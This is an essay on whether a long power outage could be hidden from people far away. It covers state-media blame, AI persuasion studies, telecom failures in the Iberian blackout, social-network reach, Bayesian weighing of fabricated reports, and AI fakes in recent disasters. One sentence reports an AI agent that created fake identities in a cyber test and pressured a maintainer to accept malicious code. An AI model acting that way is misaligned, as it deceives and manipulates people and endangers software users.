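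It is harder to establish whether shifting the blame works. In *How State-controlled Media Shapes Public Opinion?*, Rozenas, Stukal and Syunyaev started from the observation that nobody knew whether state media's efforts to protect a government's economic reputation changed citizens' attitudes. There is better evidence that Russian television can influence votes. Rozenas told Stats and Stories about a natural experiment in Ukraine in 2014, after the Ukrainian government had banned Russian channels from cable. Depending on the terrain, some homes near the border could still pick up a Russian signal over the air, and people who could receive it and watched were more likely to vote for pro-Russian parties. Those broadcasts were largely about events that viewers had not seen for themselves.

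Venezuela's government used the same method during the blackouts of 2019. On 7 March most of the country lost power, in many places for days. President Nicolás Maduro's government could hardly deny it. It blamed American sabotage, including a cyberattack on the Guri hydroelectric complex, while the opposition and many engineers blamed years of poor maintenance. Like the Spaniards who suspected a cyberattack in 2025, people in Caracas could not tell from the outage itself which account was true. The government's choice of story shows that a government has little need to persuade people that the power is on if it can keep the cause in dispute, though it does not show that Venezuelans believed the story.

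Political loyalty may affect even what people say about their own circumstances. Supporters of a governing party commonly describe the economy more favourably than its opponents do, although they shop in the same places. Some of them are probably showing support and may know better. Loyalty can also change how severe people say a problem is more easily than whether they say it exists. A committed supporter might well say that the power cuts are not as bad as people claim, but would find it harder to say that there are none. The milder answer helps anyone trying to conceal an outage, even if the speaker doesn't believe it, because the listener may be in another city.

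### Whether AI makes persuasion strong enough

Human writers and broadcasters produced all of this propaganda. AI is now more persuasive than people, at least in text, so it might succeed where they failed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something neutral, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

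In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted them to the message length and typing speed of the human debaters, they made about 12, and their advantage disappeared. Across the different groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted changes of opinion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

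Among people the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months later, the shift in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But in an outage, a false belief may do damage even if it lasts only a few days.

None of these experiments tested the second premise. The outcomes were political opinions and small gifts, and nobody tried to convince participants that a lit lamp in front of them was off. As Hackenburg and colleagues describe it, the earlier work they cite covers votes, conspiracy beliefs, moral positions, purchases and political actions such as signing petitions, none of which a person can settle by looking. An experiment on the premise would not be hard to design. Participants could observe something simple, such as the colour of a liquid or the number of objects in a box, and then talk to an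 AI system that denied it. Researchers could make the observation clearer for some participants than for others to find how clear it has to be before talk stops working.

Without such an experiment, we have to infer the likely answer from how the persuasion works. Supplying many claims should be most effective on someone who knows little that contradicts them. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. In the Bayesian formula, a light that will not come on outweighs 37 claims as easily as it outweighs one. A slightly odd taste in water is weaker evidence, so a patient, well-informed persuader might talk someone into drinking it. Someone who asks a chatbot why the power is off could also receive several dozen claims about sabotage in 15 minutes without being able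 to check any of them.

The AI system would first have to reach the person experiencing the outage. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long text conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and a blackout that kept people from charging their phones would make them harder still. A worried relative in another city or an official looking into the first reports would be easier to reach.

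## How word of an outage leaves the affected area

A relative or an official in another city learns of an outage only if word gets out, mostly through calls to the utility, emergency calls, calls to relatives, public posts, local reporters and people who leave the area. The calls and posts are volunteered reports, which people choose to send, unlike answers collected by contacting people at random. Anyone who can call or post can volunteer a report, including someone who has never been near the area.

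### What each channel needs

To report an outage to the utility, a caller needs a working phone, a free line and somebody to answer. The utility must then pass the news on, because a ministry rarely hears from callers directly. The utility can match a caller to an address and a cable, and a cluster of calls from one street helps it find the fault. But a call centre has a limited number of lines, and an outsider can fill them with unconvincing or even silent calls.

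Emergency lines can be jammed in the same way. Callers often report the effects of an outage, such as a stuck lift or a stopped breathing machine, so a dispatcher may work out that a district has lost power before anyone reports the outage itself. A mobile phone can usually make an emergency call over any operator's network within range, so emergency calls keep working a little longer than ordinary ones.

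People in the affected area can spread word of an outage by calling relatives outside it, if both have phones. It is hard to flood relatives with fake calls, because a caller posing as a woman's brother has to know that she has one and what he sounds like. Voice-cloning software makes the imitation easier, but the caller still has to find out who is related to whom.

Public posts need a data connection, but they can reach thousands of distant readers at once. They are also the easiest reports to drown out with noise, because readers in other regions cannot tell a local account from one that only looks local. A social network can carry a very large number of posts, but readers have time for only some of them.

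To get word of an outage out, a local reporter needs a way to send her story and an editor elsewhere who trusts her. Outsiders can send newsrooms false tips or publish stories under a copied logo, and checking each one takes time. They will find it harder to imitate a reporter whose number the editor already has.

People who travel out need a passable road, fuel and time. At 80 km/h, a driver can leave most affected areas within an hour or two and charge a phone on the way. Anyone online can falsely claim to have just driven out, but such claims do not put more drivers on the road. Travel also depends on electricity. Beck Peccoz (2025), in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk to network engineers, listed trains, trams and traffic lights among the things that stopped at once in the Iberian blackout, and petrol stations were also out of service. Spain's prime minister said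 rescuers had evacuated 35,000 passengers from stranded trains, according to Power Technology.

### Why long power cuts silence their own witnesses

Home internet usually fails as soon as the power does, because few households have a battery for the router. People then turn to their phones. During the Iberian blackout, Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, saw traffic to its servers from one mobile network more than double at first. Over the next several hours, that traffic fell to about half of the previous week's level.

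When mains power fails, mobile sites run on batteries, and some also have generators. Beck Peccoz estimated that mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four. Generators can run longer if someone refuels them, but tanker trucks could not do this because petrol stations were closed and roads were jammed.

The network-testing company Ookla measured the result in Portugal by recording whether phones could find any signal. As Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, reports, fewer than 0.1 per cent of users had no service before the blackout. Within two hours the figure was over 10 per cent, and at the height of the disruption that evening it was more than a third. In the worst-affected areas it passed 60 per cent. These people could not call, text or use data. The differences between operators were large:

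| Operator | Peak share of subscribers without service |
|---|---|
| MEO | just over 16% |
| NOS | nearly 30% |
| Vodafone | almost 70% |
| DIGI | over 90% |

DIGI's network losses peaked within four hours, and it took more than a day to recover. Vodafone's losses peaked after eight hours, rising in steps as groups of sites with similar batteries, such as those built to last four hours, ran out together. A MEO customer in Lisbon could probably still ring her sister abroad in the early evening, although her neighbour on DIGI had had no signal since mid-afternoon. In a smaller blackout, where most customers might use one operator, whether anyone outside heard from them could depend on the batteries that operator had chosen.

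Operators also rationed their remaining power by switching off 5G, which uses a lot of electricity, and giving priority to calls and texts. As a result, photographs and video were likely to stop getting out before words did. In the American experiments by Schiff and colleagues, a false denial worked against written stories but mostly failed against video, so an outage may first cut off the evidence that is hardest to dismiss.

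Internet traffic fell even further, but this is harder to interpret. Power Technology, citing Cloudflare, reports a drop of 90 per cent in Portugal and 80 per cent in Spain. Converge Digest reports that traffic at DE-CIX's Madrid exchange, where networks pass data to one another, fell from about 1,000 gigabits a second to 252. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on how internet exchanges depend on the power grid, gives smaller falls of 33 to 70 per cent at four major Iberian exchanges. Much of the lost traffic must have been streamed video, whereas a message saying "no power here" takes up almost no capacity. The share of phones with no signal is therefore a better guide to how many witnesses could not send word.

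Most of the failures occurred close to the witnesses. DE-CIX's equipment worked throughout, and *SPARC* reports that data centres in both countries switched to backup power and stayed in operation. There was at least one exception. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that tracks outages, found that backup diesel generators at a major data centre began to fail hours into the blackout, causing a second drop in traffic. For the most part, the long-distance network could still have carried reports, but people had no means of sending them.

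An outage is thus easiest to report in its first couple of hours, when it may look like any other fault and few people have much reason to tell anyone far away. If it ends soon, witnesses stay connected throughout. But by the time food is spoiling and pumped water is running low, many of the people with the most to report can no longer do so, partly because their phones have run down and they have no easy way to recharge them.

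Natural disasters also damage the network in other ways. The 2024 floods in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul disrupted mobile service in 263 of 497 municipalities, according to *The Role of Legacy Mobile Networks in Infrastructure Resilience* (2025). Of one operator's failed sites in Porto Alegre, the state capital, 31.6 per cent failed from water damage and 27.6 per cent from loss of power. Technicians could not reach another 25 per cent to determine the cause. The operator's 2G stations, the oldest type, failed least often, at a rate of about 22 per cent. Because 2G is suited to calls and texts, people in this flood too had a better chance of sending out words than pictures.

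Losing service also keeps noise from reaching the people in the outage. Someone without a signal cannot read a fabricated post about saboteurs, so her beliefs about the cause will come from the radio, her neighbours or her own guesses. But she cannot contradict the post either. Suppose that in one hour 1,000 residents of a town would post that their power is off, and outsiders publish 1,000 posts saying that it is on. Half of the posts a distant reader finds are true. If nine in ten of those residents then lose their connection, only 100 of the 1,100 posts are true, or about 9 per cent, even though the outsiders have written no more than before. Anyone planning to hide a long outage could therefore wait until more residents have lost their connection, when fewer false posts would be needed.

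### The Ukrainian call-centre flood of 2015

On 23 December 2015 attackers entered the computer systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and switched off substations. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government account based mainly on interviews with the companies' staff, states that the attacks came within 30 minutes of each other and cut off about 225,000 customers. The US government later attributed the attacks to the Russian state. Thousands of false calls also flooded at least one company's call centre. Sobczak and Behr's *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (2016) reports that investigators traced the calls at Prykarpattyaoblenergo, which serves the Ivano-Frankivsk region, to Russia.

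The distributors' operators could learn of an outage from their control system, which showed which substations were connected, or from customers who rang to say that the lights were off. The attackers interfered with both, but the operators still recognised the outage immediately. They were locked out of their workstations but could watch on their screens as the attackers moved the cursors and opened the circuit breakers one after another. The operators lost their view of the network only afterwards, when the attackers wiped computers. At about six in the evening, one control centre also lost its backup power.

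Analysts have disagreed about what the calls were for. *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, published in January 2016 by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, treated them as an attempt to stop customers from reporting that their power was out. By March, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which SANS wrote with E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, instead judged it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers, who could not get help or find out what was happening. Some later summaries, including the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*, still give the original explanation. The revised one fits the timing better, because there was little point in keeping the news from operators who had already seen it on their screens. The case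 is therefore not a clear example of concealment by noise, but it shows how easily an outsider can block a channel that true reports depend on.

The callers only had to keep the lines busy, not convince anyone that the power was on. The company then reduced real reports further by asking its customers not to ring, so that its staff could deal with the crisis. Those reports had become a nuisance to the people who would normally want them. The loss of these reports would have mattered more if the attackers had also made the control screens show a normal network, because the operators would then have needed the calls to learn that anything was wrong.

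SANS reports that all the companies restored service within three to six hours. At Kyivoblenergo, the distributor for the region around Kyiv, the intrusion lasted from 15:30 to 16:30, and all 80,000 affected customers had electricity again by 18:56. Field crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which they could do regardless of what the control system showed or how many false calls came in. SANS warns that a utility more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of its network this way.

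People farther away took much longer to learn the extent of the outage. On 24 December the Ukrainian outlet TSN reported that half of the Ivano-Frankivsk region had lost power, and foreign news organisations followed up its story. On 5 January Fortune (2016) still reported that only Prykarpattyaoblenergo had announced an outage, although Kyivoblenergo had told its own customers about one on the day of the attack. The American government's account, with the total of 225,000, appeared on 25 February, nine weeks after the attack. There is no sign that anybody hid the number. The foreign press had followed the story from one region and missed a notice meant for customers in another. The delay did little harm to the customers, whose power had returned on the evening of the attack.

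### How many people elsewhere know someone affected

Calls to relatives and friends are hard to flood with noise, so they could defeat concealment if enough people outside the area know someone inside it. In *How Many People Do You Know?*, McCormick, Salganik and Zheng (2010) estimated the size of Americans' personal networks by asking how many people they knew with particular first names. The average was about 600, counting only people whom the respondent knew by sight or name, could contact and had been in touch with in the past two years.

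Suppose that an outage affects 1 per cent of a country and that a person's 600 acquaintances are a random selection of its population. On average, such a person would know six people who have lost power. The chance of knowing nobody affected is 0.99^600, or about 1 in 400. Almost everybody could therefore hear about the outage from someone they know, and a flood of fabricated posts would have to compete with those accounts.

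People mostly know others who live near them, so their acquaintances are not a random sample of the population. If someone outside the affected area can expect to know m people inside it, the chance that she knows none is approximately e^(−m). If her ties cluster so heavily around her home that m is only 0.3, that chance is about 74 per cent, and most people elsewhere might know no one affected by the outage.

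Which case is closer to reality depends on how quickly ties thin out with distance. In *Social Connectedness*, Bailey, Cao and colleagues (2018) mapped the friendship links between all active Facebook users in the United States as of April 2016. For the average county, 55.4 per cent of friends lived within 50 miles, although only 1.3 per cent of the country's population did. Within 200 miles, the figures were 70.3 and 6.6 per cent. The remaining 29.7 per cent of friends were spread over 93.4 per cent of the population, so ties beyond 200 miles were about a third as common as they would be if friends were chosen at random.

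If acquaintances are spread out geographically like Facebook friends, a person with 600 of them has about 178 who live more than 200 miles away. If an outage affects 1 per cent of the country's population, all beyond that distance, it affects about 1.07 per cent of the people who live there. On average, she would know 1.9 of the people affected, and the chance that she knows none is about 15 per cent.

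Other estimates of network size are lower. *Comparing two methods for estimating network size*, by McCarty, Killworth and colleagues, gives about 291 for Americans, and a Ukrainian survey, *Size estimation of key populations and ‘bridge populations’*, gives 239. Ties to a particular group may also be unevenly spread. McCormick and colleagues cite a survey question about how many men in prison people knew, for which the answers had a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 8.0. Random mixing would make the two about equal, but a few people knew many prisoners and many knew none. *How Many People Do You Know in Prison?*, by Zheng, Salganik and Gelman (2006), models such uneven ties. In its model, the chance of knowing nobody in a group is ω^(−m/(ω−1)), where m is the mean number of group members a person knows and ω is the variance divided by the mean. With m at 1.9 and ω at 8, the chance is about 57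 per cent.

| Assumption | Expected affected acquaintances | Chance of knowing none |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ties, random selection | 6 | 0.2% |
| 600 ties, outage over 200 miles away | 1.9 | 15% |
| 291 ties, outage over 200 miles away | 0.9 | 40% |
| 239 ties, outage over 200 miles away | 0.8 | 47% |
| 600 ties, over 200 miles away, as clumped as ties to prisoners | 1.9 | 57% |
| Heavy clustering around home | 0.3 | 74% |

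The random case is unrealistic for a distant reader. The heavily clustered case is somewhat too pessimistic on average, but it may be about right for people very far away, because beyond 200 miles, doubling the distance more than halves the number of links. Links are also likely to clump. Bailey and colleagues found that Kern County in California has unusually strong ties to parts of Oklahoma and Arkansas, probably because migrants came from those areas during the Dust Bowl of the 1930s. A blackout in one of those areas might be widely known in Kern County while people in a nearer part of California had heard nothing.

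People who know somebody in the affected area may also not hear from them. McCormick and colleagues call it a transmission error when a person does not know that an acquaintance belongs to the group in question, and an outage that disables phones will cause many such errors. Even with working phones, few people would ring all 600 of their acquaintances about a power cut. If one affected acquaintance in ten gets in touch, the 1.9 in the calculation becomes 0.19, and about 83 per cent of distant people hear from nobody they know.

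However, one person is enough to bring the news into an office. Even in the heavily clustered case, where each official has a 74 per cent chance of knowing no one affected, the chance that all ten officials in an office know no one affected is 0.74^10, or about 5 per cent, if they have no acquaintances in common. Officials who grew up in the same city and went to the same universities share acquaintances, so the true chance is higher. An official who suspects a problem can also ask around, and may find a colleague with a cousin in the town.

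How easily word gets out depends partly on where the outage is. In Kern County, 57 per cent of people's friends live within 50 miles, compared with 27 per cent in San Francisco, and counties where more friends live far away tend to have higher incomes and more education. People in a poor region with mostly local ties have fewer friends in the capital to ring, even while their phones still work.

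## How fabricated reports mislead people who are far away

An official who knows nobody in the affected town has to rely on strangers. If she reads a post saying that a street there has had no power since six, how much it should change her mind depends on how often she would see such a post if the power were on. She can't learn much about that from how convincing the post sounds.

The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It is the probability of the report if the outage is real, divided by the probability of the same report if there is no outage. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

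odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

If the official starts with odds of 1 to 99 that there is an outage, a report that is 80 times more likely during an outage than without one raises the odds to 80 to 99, a probability of about 45 per cent. If the report is equally likely either way, the odds stay at 1 to 99, even if it comes with a photograph.

Fabricated outage reports about towns that have power raise the probability of seeing such a report when there is no outage. This lowers the ratio for every true report that looks similar, even if the fabricator has never heard of the town that later loses power. False claims that the power is on weaken true reports of that kind in the same way. An official who expects both kinds of fabrication has to discount every report, so her estimate of the odds of an outage stays near 1 to 99. At those odds she will probably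 do nothing, which helps anyone hiding an outage. A less careful reader may just count the posts and believe the majority.

### Reports that people volunteer

A volunteered report keeps its value only while a false one is harder to produce than a true one. Cover letters lost value as a signal when AI made them easier to tailor. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, an online labour platform where a letter closely matched to the job used to predict that an employer would reply. After the platform gave some workers an AI tool that wrote letters, their letters became better tailored, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent, and by more among experienced employers. Employers turned instead to applicants' work histories. A tailored letter isn't a lie, and less depends on it than on an outage report, but readers of outage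 posts can likewise give more weight to evidence that is still hard to fake.

NICT, a national research institute in Japan, built an automated system that sorted a tenth of all Japanese posts on X, formerly Twitter. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* reports that the system found 573 rescue requests after the Kumamoto earthquakes of 2016 and judged one of them false. In the 24 hours after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of 1 January 2024, it found 1,091 and judged 104 false. The share judged false rose from about 0.2% to about 9.5%.

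These are estimates, because the system looked for signs such as addresses that don't exist and nobody checked the posts at the scene. X counted about 21,000 posts about rescue requests among those with false or misleading content. The institute's estimate of a tenth of the posts would imply only about 1,000, so X and the institute were probably counting different things over different periods.

Many of the false requests were copies. An institute representative quoted in *False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake* described a growing number of posts that use copied or false content to gain views. Yuya Shibuya of the University of Tokyo, whose work the ministry cites, estimated that about 90 per cent of the users who posted duplicates did not normally use Japanese. Copies mislead people even when the original was true, because ten copies of one trapped family's plea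 look like pleas from ten families.

The same problem affects any reader who counts posts. Two independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 80 each have a combined ratio of 6,400, but two posts by one person provide little more evidence than one. Readers usually judge whether posts are independent by checking whether the posters have different names, histories and ways of writing. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes an AI agent that created several fake identities during a cyber test and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

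Volunteered reports can mislead even when everybody is honest, because people who choose to report differ from people who don't. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official records. One of them, which ran through Facebook, drew about 250,000 responses a week, yet a survey of that size can be no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng explains how:

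error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population, n is the number of respondents, σ is how much answers vary between people, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether they took part. In a true random sample, ρ is almost exactly zero. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) applied the formula to India, where the Facebook survey had about 25,000 respondents a week and the square root in the formula was about 224. A correlation of about 0.003 made the survey only as accurate as a random sample of two people. A smaller, properly designed survey of about 2,700 people did somewhat better, but it was still only as accurate as a random sample of nine, so a good design does not remove the problem.

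In an outage, the people who post may be those with charged phones and free time, so a map of posts could show a comfortable district as the worst affected. However, an official who only wants to know whether a town has power needs just a few good answers, not a precise percentage.

### Phoning people at random

To get sampled reports, the official can ring randomly chosen telephone subscribers in the town. Someone with a thousand fake accounts cannot add them to her list. The following calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates how few calls she needs.

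1. She starts with odds of 1 to 99 that there is an outage and wants odds of 99 to 1 before sending generators. The answers must therefore multiply her odds by 99 × 99, or 9,801.
2. If the outage is real, 80 per cent of the people she reaches report no power. The others have a generator, say, or live on a street that still has supply. If there is no outage, 1 per cent report no power because of faults in their own homes. An answer of "no power" has a likelihood ratio of 80/1, or 80, and an answer of "power on" has a ratio of 20/99, or about 0.2.
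3. Ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. During an outage, the average call adds 0.8 × ln 80 + 0.2 × ln(20/99), or about 3.19.
4. The target is ln 9,801, or about 9.19. Dividing 9.19 by 3.19 gives 2.9, so about three calls are enough on average.

The division slightly underestimates how many calls she needs, because she can only make whole calls. Two answers of "no power" bring her odds only to about 65 to 1, so she needs a third. She would make just under four calls on average.

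Now suppose that somebody controls part of the telephone network, intercepts 30 per cent of her calls and always gives the wrong answer, saying that the power is on during an outage and off when there is none. The share of answers reporting no power is then 0.7 × 80, or 56 per cent, in an outage, and 0.7 × 1 + 30, or 30.7 per cent, without one. The ratio for "no power" drops from 80 to 1.8, and the ratio for "power on" rises to 0.63. The average call adds only 0.137 to her total, so she needs about 67 calls to reach 9.19.

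| Calls intercepted | "No power" if outage is real | "No power" if there is no outage | Ratio for "no power" | Average calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1% | 80 | 3 |
| 10% | 72% | 10.9% | 6.6 | 9 |
| 20% | 64% | 20.8% | 3.1 | 21 |
| 30% | 56% | 30.7% | 1.8 | 67 |
| 40% | 48% | 40.6% | 1.2 | about 820 |
| 44.1% | 44.7% | 44.7% | 1 | no number is enough |

The last row is found by setting the two shares equal. If f is the proportion of calls intercepted, then 0.8(1 − f) = 0.01(1 − f) + f, so f = 0.79/1.79, or about 44 per cent. At that point she hears the same mix of answers whether or not the town has power.

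The interceptor in this example lies in both directions. Someone who only wanted to hide an outage would always say that the power is on. If 30 per cent of calls were intercepted in this way, 56 per cent of answers would report no power during an outage and 0.7 per cent would do so without one. The ratio for "no power" is still 80, so the same division gives between four and five calls, and the lie barely slows the official down. She needs 67 calls only if she must also allow for somebody inventing outages.

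She could also not suspect interception and keep using the ratios of 80 and 0.2. In a real outage she would still get the right answer quickly. But if the town has power and the interceptor says "no power" on 30 per cent of her calls, her calls would on average move her towards believing in an outage, and after about 40 she would be 99 per cent sure the power was out.

An interceptor does more harm by listening first and changing only the damaging answers. If 30 per cent of answers are changed this way, the shares become 50 and 31 per cent, and she needs about 118 calls. At 39.5 per cent, the answers become worthless. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves more generally that a suitable test built to withstand an adversary who corrupts data without seeing it also works against one who sees the data first but corrupts half as large a share.

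In reality she would not know the exact share of intercepted calls, and she would keep ringing until she felt sure. Stopping on that basis can invalidate an ordinary statistical test. Saha and Ramdas (2024) offer tests for this situation in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*. The user sets a limit on how much of the data an adversary might corrupt, and can then stop at any point and still control the rate of false alarms.

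Sixty-seven calls of three minutes each would take ten clerks about 20 minutes, so a ministry could make them. Intercepting 30 per cent of random calls to a town requires access to its telephone network, which is far harder to get than a supply of fake accounts. Calling through several operators would also help, because the answers on a compromised network should differ from the rest.

A more ordinary obstacle is that calls don't go through, because a long power cut also takes down the phone network. If the official counts only completed calls, she hears mostly from people whose network still works, who may also be more likely to have power. The failed calls are evidence too, since hardly anyone lacks service on an ordinary day, but she can't tell from them why the network is down. Someone may have to go door to door, as researchers did in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria.

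### Stopping trains for an undamaged bridge

A distant reader can act on a false report or ignore a true one, and guarding against either mistake makes the other more likely. Acting is the better choice when the odds that a report is true exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed emergency. If a derailment were 10,000 times as bad as needlessly closing a line (an invented figure), a railway should stop its trains whenever the odds of real damage are better than 1 to 10,000.

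After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District on the night of 3 December 2025, a picture on social media appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. According to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025), Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge. Engineers inspected the bridge and found it intact. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* reports that the line was shut for about an hour and a half, which delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

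The earthquake probably made the picture more convincing. A bridge is more likely to break after a tremor than on an ordinary night, so a report of a broken bridge is more believable then.

Unlike the delay, the picture's origin is not well documented. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the picture was suspected to be AI-generated and that nobody had opened a formal investigation. The firm also asked who pays for such delays. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as disruption of critical infrastructure, without physical damage or injury.

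In the House of Lords, a member asked what the government was doing to stop AI-generated images from suspending rail services. Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) carries the reply that Lord Hendy, a transport minister, gave on 22 December. He said Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, including those phoned in. Staff caution or stop trains and inspect the site, while colleagues compare the report with what drivers, cameras and structural sensors show. He described existing procedure and announced no new measures. That is reasonable for a single picture, since the procedure works equally well for a forged photograph and for an honest mistake about a shadow on the brickwork.

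Inspection would work less well if many pictures appeared at once. Suppose 20 pictures appear in one evening, each showing a different bridge, and five teams are available to inspect them. If each inspection takes an hour and a half, the first five bridges reopen after 1.5 hours and the last five after six. The average closure is 3.75 hours and the total is 75 hours, so 20 times as many pictures cause 50 times as many hours of closure as in Lancaster. The closures would probably also affect more trains, because the Lancaster closure was in the middle of the night.

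If one of the 20 bridges really is damaged, it can safely stay closed until a team inspects it, but a hospital whose generator is running out of fuel cannot wait. An agency with five fuel tankers and 20 urgent requests, 19 of them false, may reach the real one too late even if it takes every request seriously. After a few such evenings, its staff would be tempted to stop responding to unconfirmed requests, and would then risk ignoring a real one. Cameras and sensors are a better solution because they can confirm or rule out some reports in minutes, leaving the teams free to check the rest.

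A false report took up rescuers' time on the first night after the Noto earthquake. The Japan Times (2024) reports that a 25-year-old man in Saitama Prefecture posted about a dozen times that his family was trapped under a collapsed house. He had copied an address in Wajima from a map on his phone. Someone outside Wajima's prefecture saw the posts and alerted the city government. Police went to the address and found no collapsed house and nobody injured. The man admitted writing the posts and said he had wanted a big response. A neighbor could have seen that the house was standing, but the person who alerted the city was too far away to check.

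None of the recent disasters described below is a clear case of officials dismissing a true report because they thought it was fake. Such a dismissal leaves much less evidence than a stopped train, because nobody records an inspection that did not happen. The liar's dividend experiments cannot supply the missing evidence, because their participants did not have to decide whether to send help.

### Fakes in recent disasters

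Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, a month after OpenAI released a new version of its video generator, Sora. *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (Chan and Sobhan, 2025) describes one fabricated video of sharks in a hotel pool and another of Kingston's airport in ruins. These and similar clips drew millions of views and appeared in people's feeds alongside genuine footage by residents. Dana Morris Dixon, Jamaica's education minister, said many of the videos reaching her on WhatsApp were fake and urged people to follow official channels.

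Henry Ajder, an AI expert, told Chan and Sobhan that most of the hurricane fakes he had seen were not political and that their makers seemed to want clicks. He thought a video with millions of views could earn its creator a few thousand dollars. The Japanese journalist Jun Hori puts the reward much lower, at ¥10,000 (less than $100) for a few million views, according to *Disaster and Disinformation*, a review of his book on the subject. One man Hori interviewed needed about a minute to generate a convincing picture of homes flooded by a typhoon.

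In Venezuela, two earthquakes of magnitudes 7.2 and 7.5 struck within a minute of each other on 24 June 2026 and killed thousands of people. *La IA para desinformar sobre los terremotos en Venezuela* (Navarro Sorolla, 2026) describes AI-generated images that circulated, including false collapses and invented victims. But the most widely shared fakes included real footage of other events. 14ymedio's *Venezuela busca supervivientes entre saqueos, desinformación y casi mil muertos* traces footage of a supposed explosion in the Caracas metro, viewed more than 400,000 times on X, to an electrical fault in 2021. Footage of a collapsing building showed a demolition in Turkey after the 2023 earthquakes there, and footage of a tsunami came from Japan in 2011.

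The tsunami video may have done harm, but the evidence is mixed. La diaria's *Terremoto en Venezuela* reports that it led some people to leave the coast during the first hours of rescue work in the worst-hit area. Orinoco Tribune's *Venezuela Reports 243 People Rescued in la Guaira Following a Double Earthquake* quotes Jorge Rodríguez, the president of Venezuela's National Assembly, as saying that the people who invented the story "caused significant delays" in rescuing those trapped. He had a reason to blame others, because residents were complaining about a lack of machinery and trained rescuers. 14ymedio notes that the authorities had also issued a real tsunami alert before withdrawing it, so some of the people who fled may have been responding to that alert.

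Other Venezuelan fakes concerned the power supply and the government's response. L'Antidiplomatico's *Terremoto Venezuela*, a republished article sympathetic to the government, describes a false notice in the name of Corpoelec, the state electricity company, announcing a 24-hour national power cut minutes after the earthquakes. A resident who had lost power because of local damage could easily have taken the outage as confirmation. The article also exposes an AI-generated photograph of people sleeping in the street, posted with a question about where the authorities were, but acknowledges that many people really were sleeping outdoors because they feared aftershocks. The fake gave the government's defenders an easy answer to a complaint that was at least partly true.

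False good news circulated as well. About a month after the earthquakes, posts claimed that three people had been found alive in the ruins of a housing complex in La Guaira. El Comercio's *Noticias falsas de sobrevivientes golpean a familias a casi un mes* reports that relatives of the missing ran to the site before the civil protection agency denied the story. The relatives were close enough to check for themselves, but most of the people who shared the news were probably too far away.

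Fabricated footage also circulated when floods hit Nepal and Tibet later in the summer. A video on social media appeared to show a bomb falling on a dam, but the US Geological Survey attributed the floods to the collapse of a glacier. SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026) found that the clip had been published in May, months before the floods, and that early copies carried an AI watermark. Paula Dootson of the Queensland University of Technology told SBS that mislabelled content is the most common kind of problematic image that response agencies deal with. She said synthetic images sometimes carry a label, while footage of a past flood does not. Kimura's *Disaster misinformation raises stakes for Japan's social media users* describes how old disaster footage also resurfaced after an earthquake in Kumamoto on 28 July.

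Most of these fakes exaggerated the damage or invented a new disaster, so they were unlikely to persuade anyone that Jamaica or La Guaira was unharmed. Their makers mostly seem to have wanted attention. Such fakes could help somebody hide an outage only indirectly. An official who sees a video of a ruined airport, then learns that the airport is intact, will be slower to believe the next such video. Fakes can also take attention away from true reports. *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) reports that synthetic clips made it harder for genuine footage to get noticed during snowstorms in Russia.

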